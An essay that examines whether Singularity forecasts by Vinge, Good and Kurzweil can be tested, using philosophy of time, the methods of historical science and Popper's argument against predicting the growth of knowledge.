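# Can We Learn from the Future? The Evidence for Singularity Forecasts and How to Test Them

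## What would it mean to learn from the future?

The technological Singularity is a hypothetical transition in which technological change breaks sharply with all earlier history. In most accounts, the cause is the arrival of minds more intelligent than any human, usually machines. The idea goes back to mathematicians of the 1950s and 1960s, and its advocates have since predicted dates for it, including 2045 and sometime between 2005 and 2030. A Singularity forecast is any claim that this break will happen by a stated date or through a stated mechanism.

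Singularity forecasts are hard to assess because we normally predict how a large change will go by studying earlier ones, and people who forecast a Singularity deny that earlier changes are a good guide.

Learning from the past is easier. Suppose a river floods a town. The flood leaves traces, which are present effects from which people can work back to the event, such as a line of silt on the church wall, insurance claims and a diary entry. People also know the outcome, which is that the water reached the school but not the hospital. The council now has to correct its belief that the embankment would hold. People may argue for years about why the embankment failed, but they are arguing about something that happened, and any of them can check the evidence.

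Future events have left no evidence for us to study, so "learning from the future" must mean something other than examining such evidence. People use the phrase to mean at least three different things.

### Three senses of the phrase

Learning from the future sometimes means having evidence now of an event still to come. A flood office measures deep snow in the hills in March and warns the town about April. The warning may be excellent, but the snow is a possible cause of the flood, not a trace of it, and a slow thaw can leave the town dry. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) looked for evidence of this sort. If a Singularity was coming, he expected automation to take over increasingly high-level jobs and radical ideas to become commonplace ever sooner. If it was not, he expected the performance of computer hardware to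 begin levelling off in the early 2000s. Such signs are evidence about the Singularity only if a theory connects them with it. Someone who expects machines to take over skilled office work and then stop there will interpret the spread of automation differently.

The phrase can also mean learning from an imagined future. In a fire drill, teachers might lead the children out as if the school were burning and discover that the back gate is locked. They have learned that the gate is locked now, but the drill gives them no reason to think a fire more likely. Scenarios work in the same way. A scenario describes a course of future events to help people think, and need not be a forecast. Vinge thought that science-fiction writers were perhaps the first to feel the approach of the Singularity, because they had to write specific stories about what technology might do and found "an opaque wall across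 the future". That is evidence about how far careful writers could extrapolate, but it is much less clear whether it is also evidence about the future.

Finally, people learn when they can check a forecast against what happened. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958) gave an example in *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, his obituary of a friend. Von Neumann, who did founding work on game theory and the theory of computing, also knew ancient history in extraordinary detail. He drew forecasts from it by what Ulam called "a sort of analytic continuation" (in mathematics, a way of extending a function beyond the region where it was first given). By Ulam's account, most of his guesses about the politics before the Second World War and the fighting during it were correct. After the war he thought another calamity was extremely likely and almost immediate, but it did not come. Ulam suggested that von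 Neumann had perhaps taken too exclusively rational a view of historical events, possibly under the influence of game theory. This is a friend's recollection, without a list of the forecasts or a count of the misses, so it can't be used to calculate how accurate von Neumann was. Like the flood example, though, it includes a known outcome, a belief that proved wrong, and an attempt to find the error.

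Learning from a forecast once it comes due is the only kind of learning from the future that directly resembles learning from history, because by then the outcome is in the past. But it comes late, and if a forecast of the end of the human era comes true, the lesson may be of little use. The statistician I. J. Good (1965), in a passage of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* that Vinge quotes, thought it more probable than not that someone would build a machine far beyond human intellect within the twentieth century. The century ended without one, so a reader in 2001 could learn something about Good's date, thirty-six years after he gave it, though not much, since "more probable than not" leaves room for a miss. The same reader could learn almost nothing about what such a machine would do once it existed.

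### Where the Singularity came from

Ulam's obituary of von Neumann, published a year after his death, introduced the word "singularity" to the subject. In it, Ulam paraphrased a conversation between the two friends about the ever accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching an "essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs in their familiar form could not continue. The paraphrase describes only how things seemed, gives no date and does not mention intelligent machines. Vinge, too, remarked that von Neumann still seemed to have ordinary progress in mind. Later writers have read more into the passage than it supports. *The Singularity Controversy* (Eden, 2016), a survey for a London think tank, states that von Neumann forecast the Singularity's arrival.

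The metaphor has two sources. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a quantity grows to infinity, as a constant divided by a number approaching zero does. In physics, it is the centre of a black hole, surrounded by an event horizon that hides whatever happens inside from outside observers. The literature still mixes the first image, which suggests limitless growth, with the second, which suggests ignorance. Eden considers the black hole the true origin. He also finds acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence in every careful account, though their authors reason from these features differently.

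In a 2007 post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, separated accounts of the singularity into accelerating change, the intelligence explosion and what he called the event horizon, or horizon claim. He complained that people kept mashing the three into "Singularity paste".

**Accelerating change.** In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2001) argued that nearly everyone wrongly expects the coming decades to bring change at the pace they remember, when the pace itself is rising. He estimated that the rate of technical progress doubles about every decade. Smooth doubling at that rate would produce roughly 15,000 years of progress in a century, measured at the starting year's pace. Kurzweil, who thought the doubling was itself getting quicker, gave 20,000. He also plotted the computing speed that a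 thousand dollars would buy, using 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. He found that it doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. If the pattern continues, change becomes so fast that Kurzweil called it "a rupture in the fabric of human history".

Kurzweil acknowledges that his curve contains no rupture. Growth stays finite at every date, and the singularity looks like a break only from the limited viewpoint of present humans. In hyperbolic growth, by contrast, the doubling time shrinks so fast that the formula reaches infinity at a finite date. A formula for world population published in 1960, for example, reaches infinity on 13 November 2026. Kurzweil predicts the singularity for 2045, and he told the radio programme Science Friday, in an interview about his 2024 book, that he was sticking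 with that date.

**The intelligence explosion.** Good argued from a definition, without extrapolating a curve. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and so on. Yudkowsky gave the strong version a numerical condition borrowed from nuclear fission. Each improvement has to set off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. If the number stays below one, the process fizzles out. Forethought's later restatement, *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, distinguishes three feedback loops, in which AI systems might improve AI software, chip technology, or chip production. The software loop has the shortest delays, and the production loop has the longest because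 it requires building factories.

**The horizon claim.** Vinge accepted the runaway and added that it limits what we can know about the future. He described the Singularity as a point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He could offer only analogies for what would happen a month or two afterwards, chiefly the rise of humankind among the animals. Good had already conceded part of this when he declined to guess what principles ultraintelligent machines would use to design their successors.

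In the strict version of the horizon, no one can predict the actions of a mind smarter than their own. Yudkowsky illustrated this with chess: to know where Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, would move, you would have to play at Deep Blue's level. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, turned this into a short proof by contradiction. A person who could accurately predict all of a superintelligence's decisions could make the same decisions and would therefore be as intelligent as it is, but a superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than any person. The proof covers only specific actions. Deep Blue's developers could not predict its moves, but they could predict that it would try to win, and it did win. Yampolskiy also quotes critics of Vinge. The philosopher Nick Bostrom expected a superintelligence to spread into space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, and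 Michael Nielsen pointed out that the laws of physics rule out some futures whoever is in charge.

So the strict claim looks too strong. The chess example makes the objection look a little stronger than it is, though, because everyone knows beforehand what counts as winning at chess, and nobody has a comparable rule for a mind whose aims are unknown. Vinge himself speculated about what lies beyond the wall, suggesting later in the same essay that superhuman beings would communicate at bandwidths far above those of speech or writing. Kurzweil rejected the wall outright. In the 1980s he too had found it hard to see past the arrival of machines more intelligent than people, but by 2001 he held that humans can think abstractly enough to say meaningful things about life afterwards.

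### Why the versions need different evidence

A reader can accept the modest forms of all these claims: that change speeds up, that smarter minds would speed it up further, and that the result would be strange. But the strong forms contradict each other. Yudkowsky gives the example of a forecaster who extends Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of superhuman machines to predict the state of computing in 2099. If the intelligence explosion happens, progress will be far ahead of that curve by then, and if the strict horizon claim is right, nobody can say anything about 2099.

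The three claims also need different kinds of evidence. Kurzweil extrapolates from past rates of progress, so his case weakens if later rates depart from the trend. Good argues from a mechanism, so a smooth historical curve would neither prove his case nor weaken it. His case would suffer if the difficulty of designing each better machine grew faster than the designers' ability. Vinge's horizon claim is that we cannot predict what lies beyond the Singularity, so it cannot supply a date. He based his date largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. His essay thus combines an extrapolation up to the event, a mechanism much like Good's for the event itself, and the claim that what follows is unpredictable. A detailed description of life after the Singularity, written beforehand and correct by more than luck, would be strong evidence against that last claim.

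The differences matter in practice. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said that the Singularity was under way and that it was part of one exponential curve with no decisive tipping point. Kurzweil's definition might accommodate that, but Vinge's hardly can, since on his account the old models should have stopped working.

### Some terms of forecasting

People can often predict an event without being able to explain it, or explain it without being able to predict when it will happen. A driver who has noticed that her car won't start on frosty mornings can use the weather report to predict whether it will start tomorrow, even if she doesn't know the cause. Her mechanic can identify the cause as a dying battery but still not know which morning it will fail for good. Kurzweil is closer to the driver, because he has dates but his explanation is much less precise than his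 data. Good is closer to the mechanic. His argument explains why progress would run away but not why the first machine should arrive in one decade rather than another, so his twentieth-century date needed separate support.

A trend is a pattern in what has happened so far, while a law states what must happen under given conditions. A girl who grows six centimetres a year between the ages of five and ten is following a trend, but it won't continue until she is forty, when it would make her over three metres tall. Kurzweil calls his pattern a law, and much of the dispute is about whether it is one. He reports that Randy Isaac, a head of research at IBM, regarded even Moore's law as a set of industry expectations and goals. Kurzweil himself expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and another technology to continue the growth of computing, which shows how much he relied on the wider pattern. The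 difference between trends and laws also matters to Karl Popper's case against historicism, the belief that history follows laws that people can use to predict its course.

A reference class is the set of past cases with which someone compares a new one. If a builder promises a new kitchen in six weeks, the householder can study the builder's plan, or she can ask ten neighbours how long their kitchens took. If eight of the ten ran late, the base rate of delay in that class is eight in ten. The difficulty is deciding which neighbours to ask. The writer Charles Platt objected, as Vinge reported, that enthusiasts for artificial intelligence had been making claims like Vinge's for thirty years. Vinge's forecast looks poor when compared with those claims. Vinge preferred to compare the Singularity with the rise of humankind, but that reference class has only one member, which is too few for a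 useful base rate.

Vinge did take one lesson from Platt. Because "within thirty years" can slide forward forever, he fixed the dates and wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. Fixed dates make it almost possible to resolve the forecast, meaning to settle it as true or false by a rule stated beforehand. But one of the several routes Vinge allowed was an interface between people and computers so intimate that its users "may reasonably be considered superhumanly intelligent", and two honest judges could still disagree at the end of 2030 about whether an interface met that description.

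Nobody has traces of a Singularity to examine or an outcome to check forecasts against. What can anyone know about such a transition before it happens, and how can others test such claims before and after the predicted date?

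## Why is there evidence of the past but not of the future?

A flood leaves a line of silt on a church wall afterwards, but no mark beforehand. This is odd because the basic laws of physics work almost equally well in both directions of time. If someone films two billiard balls colliding and plays the film backwards, the collision still looks consistent with those laws. So something else has to explain why the present is full of traces of past events and contains none of future ones. The philosophers Hans Reichenbach, David Lewis and David Albert each tried to say what it is.

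### How events leave traces

In his 1956 book on the direction of time, Reichenbach began with coincidences. Suppose a river floods one year in ten. In a flood year, each cellar on the street has a 90% chance of filling with water. In other years it has a 10% chance, from causes such as burst pipes. Any one cellar then fills in 18% of years. If the cellars filled independently, two neighbours would both have wet cellars in about 3% of years, but they both do in 9%. The flood explains the difference. Once you know whether the river flooded, you learn nothing more about your own cellar by looking at your neighbour's.

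Reichenbach called an event like the flood a common cause, and noticed that common causes come before the coincidences they explain. The two neighbours may later write a joint letter of complaint, but the letter doesn't explain why both cellars filled. Coincidences in the present are therefore evidence about the past, and this evidence quickly gets stronger as they accumulate. One wet cellar raises the probability of a flood from 10% to 50%, a second raises it to 90%, and a third to almost 99%.

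Reichenbach connected this asymmetry with the second law of thermodynamics, by which the disorder, or entropy, of an isolated system tends to increase. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Fork Asymmetry and the Second Law of Thermodynamics* illustrates this with footprints on a beach. Sand doesn't form footprints by itself, so someone must have walked there earlier. This explains why we treat unexpected order as a record. The usual objection is that the explanation leaves out too many records. A bombed street is more disordered than it was before the bombing, but it is just as good a record as the footprints.

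In *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow*, Lewis (1979) explained traces without relying on order. He imagined that President Nixon presses the button to launch a nuclear war, but a tiny miracle stops the signal in the wire. There is no war, but Nixon's fingerprint is on the button, his gin bottle is emptier, a tape has recorded the click, and light carrying the image of his finger is travelling into space. Removing every trace would take an enormous miracle, because wiping the tape would leave the fingerprint, whereas one small change beforehand would have stopped him from pressing the button.

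Lewis concluded that later events overdetermine earlier ones. Given the laws of nature, many separate combinations of traces would each be enough to establish that Nixon pressed the button, so a detective who misses the fingerprint may still find the tape. It is much rarer for an event to have several separate sets of earlier conditions that would each be enough to produce it, as when two bullets pierce a man's heart at the same moment. Lewis added that most traces are too small, scattered or complicated for any detective to read.

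Lewis admitted that he did not know how to connect his asymmetry with entropy. Adam Elga addressed that connection in *Statistical Mechanics and the Asymmetry of Counterfactual Dependence*, arguing that Lewis's analysis fails for processes that thermodynamics makes irreversible. If there is a fried egg in a pan, Lewis's analysis requires that the laws rule out its being there unless someone cracked it. But if you shifted the egg's molecules by an invisible amount and used the same laws to work backwards, you would almost certainly arrive at a bizarre past in which nobody cracked an egg. Traces like the fried egg are therefore enough to establish what happened only if we can assume that the past was not like that.

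Albert made an assumption of this kind in *Time and Chance* (2000). His Past Hypothesis is that the universe began in a state of very low entropy. To see how it helps, suppose a rain gauge has two centimetres of water in it on Monday. The water is a record of weekend rain only if the gauge was empty, its ready state, on Friday. We can use a record to work out what happened between two times because we know something about both. A weather forecaster knows only about the present and has to use laws to work forwards.

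But how do we know the gauge was empty on Friday? Perhaps the caretaker wrote it down, but then we have to assume the page was blank before he wrote on it, and so on. Albert ends the regress with the beginning of the universe, which serves as a ready state for everything. Nobody knows of a similarly special state at the end of the universe, so we can't infer events between now and then in the same way.

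Albert and his ally Barry Loewer claim that the low-entropy beginning leaves only a narrow range of pasts probable. Stradis (2024), in *Present records of the Past Hypothesis*, argues that this is circular because they can't explain why it does so without relying on the records they set out to explain. Huggett (2014), in *Reading the Past in the Present*, objects instead that a system that gathers and uses information could know more about the past than Albert's assumptions imply.

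These philosophers disagree about why the asymmetry exists, but not about whether it does. A geologist can rely on it without settling the argument.

### The search for a smoking gun

The philosopher Carol Cleland used the asymmetry to defend geology, palaeontology and other historical sciences against the charge that they are inferior because nobody can repeat the past in a laboratory. In *Methodological and Epistemic Differences between Historical Science and Experimental Science* (2002), she argues that historical scientists propose rival explanations for puzzling traces and then search for a "smoking gun", a further trace that clearly shows one of those explanations to be the best. Because most events leave many traces, the search has a good chance of success.

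Her main example is the extinction of the dinosaurs at the end of the Cretaceous period. Before 1980, scientists had proposed causes including disease, climate change, volcanoes and an asteroid. In 1980, Luis and Walter Alvarez reported that a thin layer of rock from that time contained about ten parts per billion of the metal iridium, more than thirty times the normal level. Iridium is rare in the Earth's crust but more common in asteroids and in the mantle below it. This left two plausible sources of the iridium, an asteroid and volcanoes.

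Four years later, other researchers found extensive deposits of shocked quartz in the same layer. Shocked quartz has microscopic damage from sudden, extreme pressure. By 1988 geologists had established that volcanoes do not produce it and that it occurs only in impact craters and at the sites of nuclear explosions. That convinced most of them that an asteroid had hit the Earth.

They then looked for a crater and found one at Chicxulub in Mexico, which Cleland describes as about 65 million years old and 200 to 300 kilometres across. The crater supported the hypothesis, but geologists would not have given the hypothesis up if they had failed to find one, because movements of the Earth's crust could have destroyed the crater. The layer also contains tiny glass droplets, soot, and carbon molecules with gases from space trapped inside them. Cleland argues that these and the quartz would have been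 enough even without the iridium.

An impact did not by itself explain the extinction, however, because the dinosaurs might have died out slowly, for other reasons. Their fossils were too few to show whether they disappeared within a few years or over as much as half a million years. So Peter Ward studied ammonites, shelled sea creatures that left far more fossils, and his results helped to persuade palaeontologists that the extinctions were rapid and worldwide.

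A smoking gun can favour a hypothesis only over rivals that someone has thought of. In 1996 a team led by David McKay proposed that a Martian meteorite contained the remains of microbes. About a quarter of the tiny magnetite crystals in it had a shape and purity that scientists otherwise knew only from bacteria. The team called these crystals a smoking gun, but most scientists were unconvinced because an unknown chemical process might have made them. When Cleland wrote, researchers had found no other trace as hard to explain without life.

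### What would a Singularity's smoking gun be?

To tell whether something is a trace of an event, we can ask whether it would still be there if the event had not happened. Without an impact, there would be no layer of shocked quartz. Here are the most promising candidates for a Singularity:

- **Cheaper computing.** The cheap computing on Kurzweil's curve might help to cause a Singularity.
- **Automation of skilled work.** Vinge listed this as a sign to watch for. If a Singularity follows, the automation will have been an early stage of it.
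- **Machines that help to design machines.** These would be the first turns of Good's loop, and so both an early stage and a cause of later ones.
- **Investment and plans.** A company may build a data centre because its directors expect a Singularity. The building is an effect of their expectation, and they could be wrong.
- **The first ultraintelligent machine.** This is the strongest candidate, but on Good's account it would start the intelligence explosion, which might still fizzle out.

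Suppose that a war in 2031 destroys the world's chip factories and there is never a Singularity. Everything on this list that exists today would still be exactly as it is. Lewis pointed out that later events normally make no difference to how things were earlier. So none of the candidates, however impressive, can be an effect of a future Singularity.

Causes are also weaker evidence than traces, as Cleland illustrates with a house fire. A short circuit causes a fire only if something nearby can burn and no sprinkler puts it out. An investigator can work back from the burnt wiring to the short circuit, but an electrician who notices the faulty wiring a week earlier can't be sure that there will be a fire. Someone who notices rapid progress in machine intelligence is in the electrician's position, with many more possible obstacles to consider, including electricity shortages, new laws and problems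 that turn out to be harder than expected.

If the Singularity has already begun, as Sam Altman claimed in July 2026, it will have left traces that people can study. But those traces come only from the part that has happened. They could show that technology has changed very quickly since some date, but not whether the change will break with all earlier history or slow down.

Evidence from an early stage can still be excellent. We can tell without any trace of the birth that a woman who is eight months pregnant will very probably give birth soon, because we know how millions of other pregnancies went. There have been no earlier Singularities to learn from, so a leading indicator of one (a measurable sign that should change beforehand) has to rest on theory.

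### Lost pasts and predictable futures

Traces do not last forever, and the philosopher Derek Turner has argued that much of the past is beyond recovery. In *A second look at the colors of the dinosaurs*, Turner (2015) borrows an example from Elliott Sober. If you drop a ball from the rim of a bowl, it comes to rest at the bottom, and nobody who sees it there can tell which part of the rim it came from. Similarly, two hypotheses may fit all the available fossil evidence equally well, while what we know about fossilisation gives us reason to think no better evidence will turn up.

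Turner's own example was the colour of dinosaurs. In 2005 he predicted that we would probably never know it, but he was proved wrong within a few years. In 2008 Jakob Vinther and colleagues showed that fossil feathers can preserve melanosomes, tiny sacs of pigment whose shape varies with their colour. By 2010 another team had used them to infer that the small dinosaur *Sinosauropteryx* had reddish-brown stripes on its tail. Scientists had known about fossil feathers since 1861, but according to Turner nobody before Vinther had thought to look for melanosomes in them.

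The method has its own difficulties. NC State's *True Colors* (2015) raises the possibility that some apparent melanosomes are impressions of microbes that once coated the feather. One team concluded that the wing feathers of *Archaeopteryx* were black, while another used X-rays to map the remains of the pigment and concluded that they were lighter with black edges and tips. Turner accepts that he lost but denies that one success justifies general optimism. Scientists have to investigate case by case how much information has survived, and he thinks it unclear whether they will ever be able to say much about the colour of dinosaur skin.

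Adrian Currie is more hopeful. In *Rock, Bone, and Ruin* (2018), he calls historical scientists "methodological omnivores" because they use whatever methods they can find. Palaeontologists identified a new species of extinct platypus from a single tooth, for instance. When traces are scarce, scientists can compare an extinct animal with living ones, simulate a process on a computer, or infer one fact about the past from another. For example, we can infer from the size of the largest dinosaurs that they ate a great deal, even if none of their meals has survived.

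People who forecast a Singularity can use analogies and simulations too, but they can't check the results in the same way. A palaeontologist who simulates how a dinosaur walked can compare the result with fossil footprints. Forecasters do have one advantage over people who study the past, which we can't manipulate, as Turner points out in *Making Prehistory*. They can experiment on the possible causes of a future event, and measure how much present machines speed up the design of new ones.

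Such experiments need careful interpretation, as one about the origin of life shows. In 1953 Stanley Miller and Harold Urey passed electrical discharges through methane, hydrogen, ammonia and water and produced amino acids, some of the building blocks of life. Cleland argues that this tested only whether amino acids could form under those conditions, though many people took it as a test of the theory that life began in a "primordial soup". Scientists later found that amino acids form under many other conditions, and came to doubt that the early atmosphere contained much methane or ammonia. An experiment on today's machines could likewise fail to test the claim that a Singularity is coming.

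We know some future events better than most of ancient history. A solar eclipse will cross Cornwall on 23 September 2090. Astronomers can calculate eclipses centuries ahead, but nobody knows where in Alexandria the tomb of Alexander the Great stood. Lewis remarked that our knowledge of the past differs from our knowledge of the future in degree, and sometimes not by much.

Astronomers can predict the eclipse in 2090 without any traces of it because they know the present positions and speeds of the Sun, Earth and Moon, and have laws of motion that fit thousands of earlier eclipses. Hardly anything else affects the result, although slight, irregular changes in the Earth's rotation make it harder to predict where the shadow will fall in the distant future. A Singularity, by contrast, would depend on what engineers discover, what investors fund and what governments allow, including how all of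 them react to forecasts of it.

Our knowledge of an event therefore depends less on whether it is past or future than on whether we have surviving traces of it or stable laws from which to infer it. We have traces of the asteroid and laws for the eclipse. We have no traces of a Singularity, so a confident forecast would need laws, or at least regularities stable enough to base predictions on.

| | Asteroid impact | Eclipse in 2090 | Singularity |
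|---|---|---|---|
| **Traces** | Iridium, shocked quartz, a crater | None | None |
| **Laws** | Physics and chemistry, used to interpret the traces | Laws of motion and gravity, used to calculate the date | None that forecasters agree on |
| **Similar past events** | Other impacts | Thousands of eclipses | Only disputed analogies |
| **Can people affect it?** | No | No | Yes |
| **Main source of error** | Lost traces, or a rival explanation nobody has considered | Changes in the Earth's rotation | A missing cause, or a trend that stops |

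## Can the growth of knowledge be predicted?

Astronomers can forecast an eclipse in 2090 because they have reliable laws of motion. The philosopher Karl Popper argued that nobody could have such laws for human history, because history depends on what people discover, and nobody can know a discovery before someone makes it. His main targets were Marxists, but his argument looks even more damaging to Singularity forecasts, since a Singularity would consist largely of discoveries.

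### Popper's argument

Popper set out the argument in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957):

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. We have no rational or scientific way to predict how our knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore, we cannot predict the future course of history.

He concluded that there could be no theoretical history to match theoretical physics, and that historicism therefore failed.

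*Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"* (McDonough, 2021) illustrates this with Thomas Malthus, who predicted that population would soon outgrow the food supply and cause mass starvation. Malthus used the best knowledge of his day, but he could not allow for the better farming methods developed later. McDonough thinks that Popper's argument defeats theories that claim scientific laws of history, such as Marx's, but not Oswald Spengler's theory, which rested on intuition. Singularity forecasts that extend curves of computing power are more like Marx's theory in this respect.

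The argument depends on the claim that we can't predict our future knowledge. Popper found it convincing in itself that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow", but he admitted that this was not a proof. The blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes his description of a separate proof, published in 1982, that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results. Roughly, a computer that printed Friday's answer on Monday would have finished Friday's calculation on Monday. If the proof works, it applies to an ultraintelligent machine as much as to us. But it only covers predicting one's own results, so it doesn't rule out a cleverer outsider predicting them.

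Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that Popper's claim is true only by definition. If "future knowledge" means what people will know later and don't know now, then we don't have any of it, but that doesn't show that there will be any. Similarly, a professor can correctly tell his class that they can't know the answers to exam questions they don't know the answers to, without showing that the exam contains any such questions.

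So Popper has not shown by logic alone that people will discover anything important. That hardly matters in practice, because they always have, and even the critic who raised the objection would bet that they will again. The same article makes a more serious point: some developments may happen whatever people discover. Popper allowed for this, saying that his argument rules out predicting historical developments only to the extent that the growth of knowledge may influence them. No likely discovery will change the Moon's orbit before 2090, but discoveries could bring about, delay or prevent a Singularity.

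The argument also applies to confident sceptics. Malthus was wrong because he underestimated how much people would discover. Anyone who is certain that no machine will ever surpass human intellect is also predicting how knowledge will grow.

### The invention of the wheel

The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre gave a more vivid version of the argument in *After Virtue* (1981). Two people in the Stone Age are discussing the future, and one predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. The other asks what a wheel is. The forecaster describes the rim, the spokes and the hub, then realises that he has just invented the wheel himself, so nobody is going to invent it later.

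MacIntyre meant this to apply to any invention or discovery that consists mainly in working out "a radically new concept" (quoted in *Unpredicatibility of the Future of Science*, a post on a University of Turku blog). Another post on that blog, *The Hard Problem of Future of Science*, imagines someone in 1901 predicting the general theory of relativity. To say exactly what they were predicting, they would have needed Einstein's field equations, so they would have had to formulate the theory before Einstein did.

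*Unpredictability of the Future of Science* also describes an argument about evidence. Suppose a theory implies a surprising fact. Until we believe the fact, we don't have enough reason to believe the theory, and once we have discovered the fact, it is too late to predict it.

This goes too far. In 1846 Urbain Le Verrier used irregularities in the orbit of Uranus to calculate the position of an unknown planet, and astronomers found Neptune within a degree of it. They already had good reason to trust Newton's theory, because it worked for the other planets. Le Verrier could also describe his planet beforehand, because everybody knew what a planet was. MacIntyre might reply that Le Verrier had therefore discovered Neptune himself, and many historians would agree.

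### What the argument leaves open

Suppose the Stone Age forecaster had instead predicted that within ten years one person would be able to move a load that now takes four. He would have described what an invention would achieve without describing the invention. He might be wrong, but he wouldn't be contradicting himself. Kurzweil's forecasts of computing power are similar, because they give a speed without specifying the technology. Good also defined an ultraintelligent machine by what it could do, so he could predict that someone would build one without knowing how.

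People can sometimes also predict when they will learn something. When the Human Genome Project began in 1990, its planners expected to have the sequence by 2005, and in 2003 they announced that they had finished. They didn't know the sequence in 1990, but they knew roughly how long it was and had a method for reading it, so most of the remaining work was to make the method faster and cheaper.

Fusion power is a harder case. *Unpredicatibility of the Future of Science* points out that people pay for expensive fusion experiments without knowing whether fusion will be commercially useful, because the experiments have a good chance of settling the question. We can therefore expect an answer without knowing what it will be, but we can't infer a date for a working power station from that.

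Whether anyone can predict when an ultraintelligent machine will arrive depends on which of these cases it resembles. If engineers can build one by applying known methods on a larger scale, they can estimate the remaining work, as the planners of the genome project did. If they need an idea that nobody has had yet, as the invention of the wheel did, they can't estimate the remaining work in this way.

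The philosopher Rescher (2012), in *The problem of future knowledge*, adds that we usually have to choose between a detailed forecast and a safe one. Someone looking at a tree might estimate that it is 25 feet tall, be fairly sure it is between 20 and 30, and be completely sure it is between an inch and a hundred yards. Similarly, it is fairly safe but not very informative to predict that machines will do more intellectual work in a hundred years than they do now. A forecast of superhuman machines in 2045 is much more informative and much easier to get wrong. Even experts' broad forecasts can fail. Rescher quotes Robert Millikan, a Nobel laureate in physics, who thought it highly improbable that there was any appreciable subatomic energy to tap.

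### Trends, laws and prophecies

Popper warned that a trend, unlike a law, may last for thousands of years and then stop within a decade, because it depends on conditions that can change. But he thought that if we can explain a trend and identify the conditions that sustain it, we can predict that it will continue as long as those conditions last. He thought historicists forgot about the conditions and treated trends as if nothing could stop them.

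He also thought that we can't find a law by watching a single process. Someone who had carefully studied one caterpillar, but had never seen or heard of another, could not predict that it would turn into a butterfly. The website Farnam Street applies this to technology. We can easily find evidence that technology has become more complex, but that doesn't establish a law that it must. The caterpillar is an awkward example for both sides of the Singularity debate, because it shows that something can change abruptly and that its past may give no warning of the change.

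In a 2017 blog post, *The same old historicism, now on AI*, Perone accuses Kurzweil and other futurists of the mistake that Popper described. He objects to their presenting "exponential laws" as if these made their predictions scientific, not to their making predictions. He quotes Popper's remark that prophets run little risk of exposure, because they can always say that less sweeping predictions are permissible.

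Popper distinguished prophecies from technological predictions. A forecast that a typhoon is coming is a prophecy, because we can't prevent the typhoon, only shelter from it. An example of a technological prediction is that a shelter will survive a typhoon only if it has concrete buttresses on its north side. An essay from the Mises Institute summarizes the two forms as "A will happen" and "if you want A, do B". We can test the second kind by doing B and seeing whether we get A.

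Vinge's 1993 essay opens with the prophecy that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years and that "shortly after, the human era will be ended". Popular Science's *The End Is A.I.* quotes this claim and describes the essay as partly "secular prophecy". Good mainly argues that if someone builds an ultraintelligent machine, it will design better ones. This conditional claim is more like the engineer's prediction, but it is much harder to test. The engineer can build a shelter and wait for a storm, but nobody can test Good's claim until the machine exists.

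*Historicism, Science Fiction, and the Singularity* places speculation about the Singularity on the border between technological prediction and prophecy. People see the Singularity as a product of human ingenuity, but also as a sign that human reason has permanent limits. The paper examines Iain M. Banks's novels and Bruce Sterling's story "The Beautiful and the Sublime", and concludes that imagining life among superior machines requires us to be even more sceptical than Popper was about our understanding of history.

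"On the border" fairly describes the Singularity as a whole, but we can assess its parts separately. Engineers can test whether a machine helps them design a better one, but they have no comparable test for the claim that human reason will never understand what such machines do.

### Predicting the winner without the moves

As with Deep Blue, people can often predict who will win a game of chess without predicting the moves, and they can use chess ratings to calculate the expected score. A player rated 400 points above her opponent should score about 91 points in a hundred games, counting a draw as half a point. This prediction requires knowing that she wants to win and that greater skill makes a difference in chess, unlike in noughts and crosses, where even the best player can only draw with a careful opponent.

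The chess example shows that Popper's argument doesn't rule out an intelligence explosion, because Good can predict that machines will design better machines without predicting any of the designs. But it doesn't show that Good's prediction is right. Designing machines might be like chess, with room for skill far beyond the human level, or more like noughts and crosses, if the best possible designs are only slightly better than those people can find. We know from the games people have played that skill matters in chess, but nobody has watched superhuman machines design their successors. We may not learn how much they could improve on human designs until someone builds them.

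The example also weakens Vinge's horizon claim. As a mind becomes more capable, we become less able to predict what it will do but more confident that it will get what it wants. Yampolskiy quotes the term "Vingean uncertainty" for this. He also cites Israeli and Goldenfeld, who studied physical processes so complicated that we can find out exactly what they will do only by letting them run. They used cellular automata, simple programs that update a grid of cells, and found that they could sometimes predict the large-scale pattern by ignoring the small-scale detail.

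However, being confident that a mind will get what it wants doesn't help us much if we don't know what it wants. If a grandmaster takes over one side of a beginners' game and we don't know which, we can predict that the grandmaster will win but not whether White or Black will. Bostrom's answer, which Yampolskiy also quotes, was that people will create the first superintelligences and should be able to influence their values. To predict the world after the Singularity, we would then have to predict what those people will value, which is still difficult, and assume that they will succeed in giving the machines the values they intend.

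Another way to predict past the horizon is to rely on subjects we understand well. For example, even a vastly superior mind should be unable to turn lead into gold by ordinary chemistry. One reply is that people in the tenth century could not have anticipated what people in the twentieth could do, though both had human brains, and that we, like earlier generations, may not have found the true laws of nature. *The Hard Problem of Future of Science* describes the general difficulty that we have to trust present science to forecast future science, even though future scientists may replace it. This risk varies by subject. Chemists have tested their rules about lead and gold very thoroughly, but nobody has a comparable understanding of how a superhuman mind might influence people.

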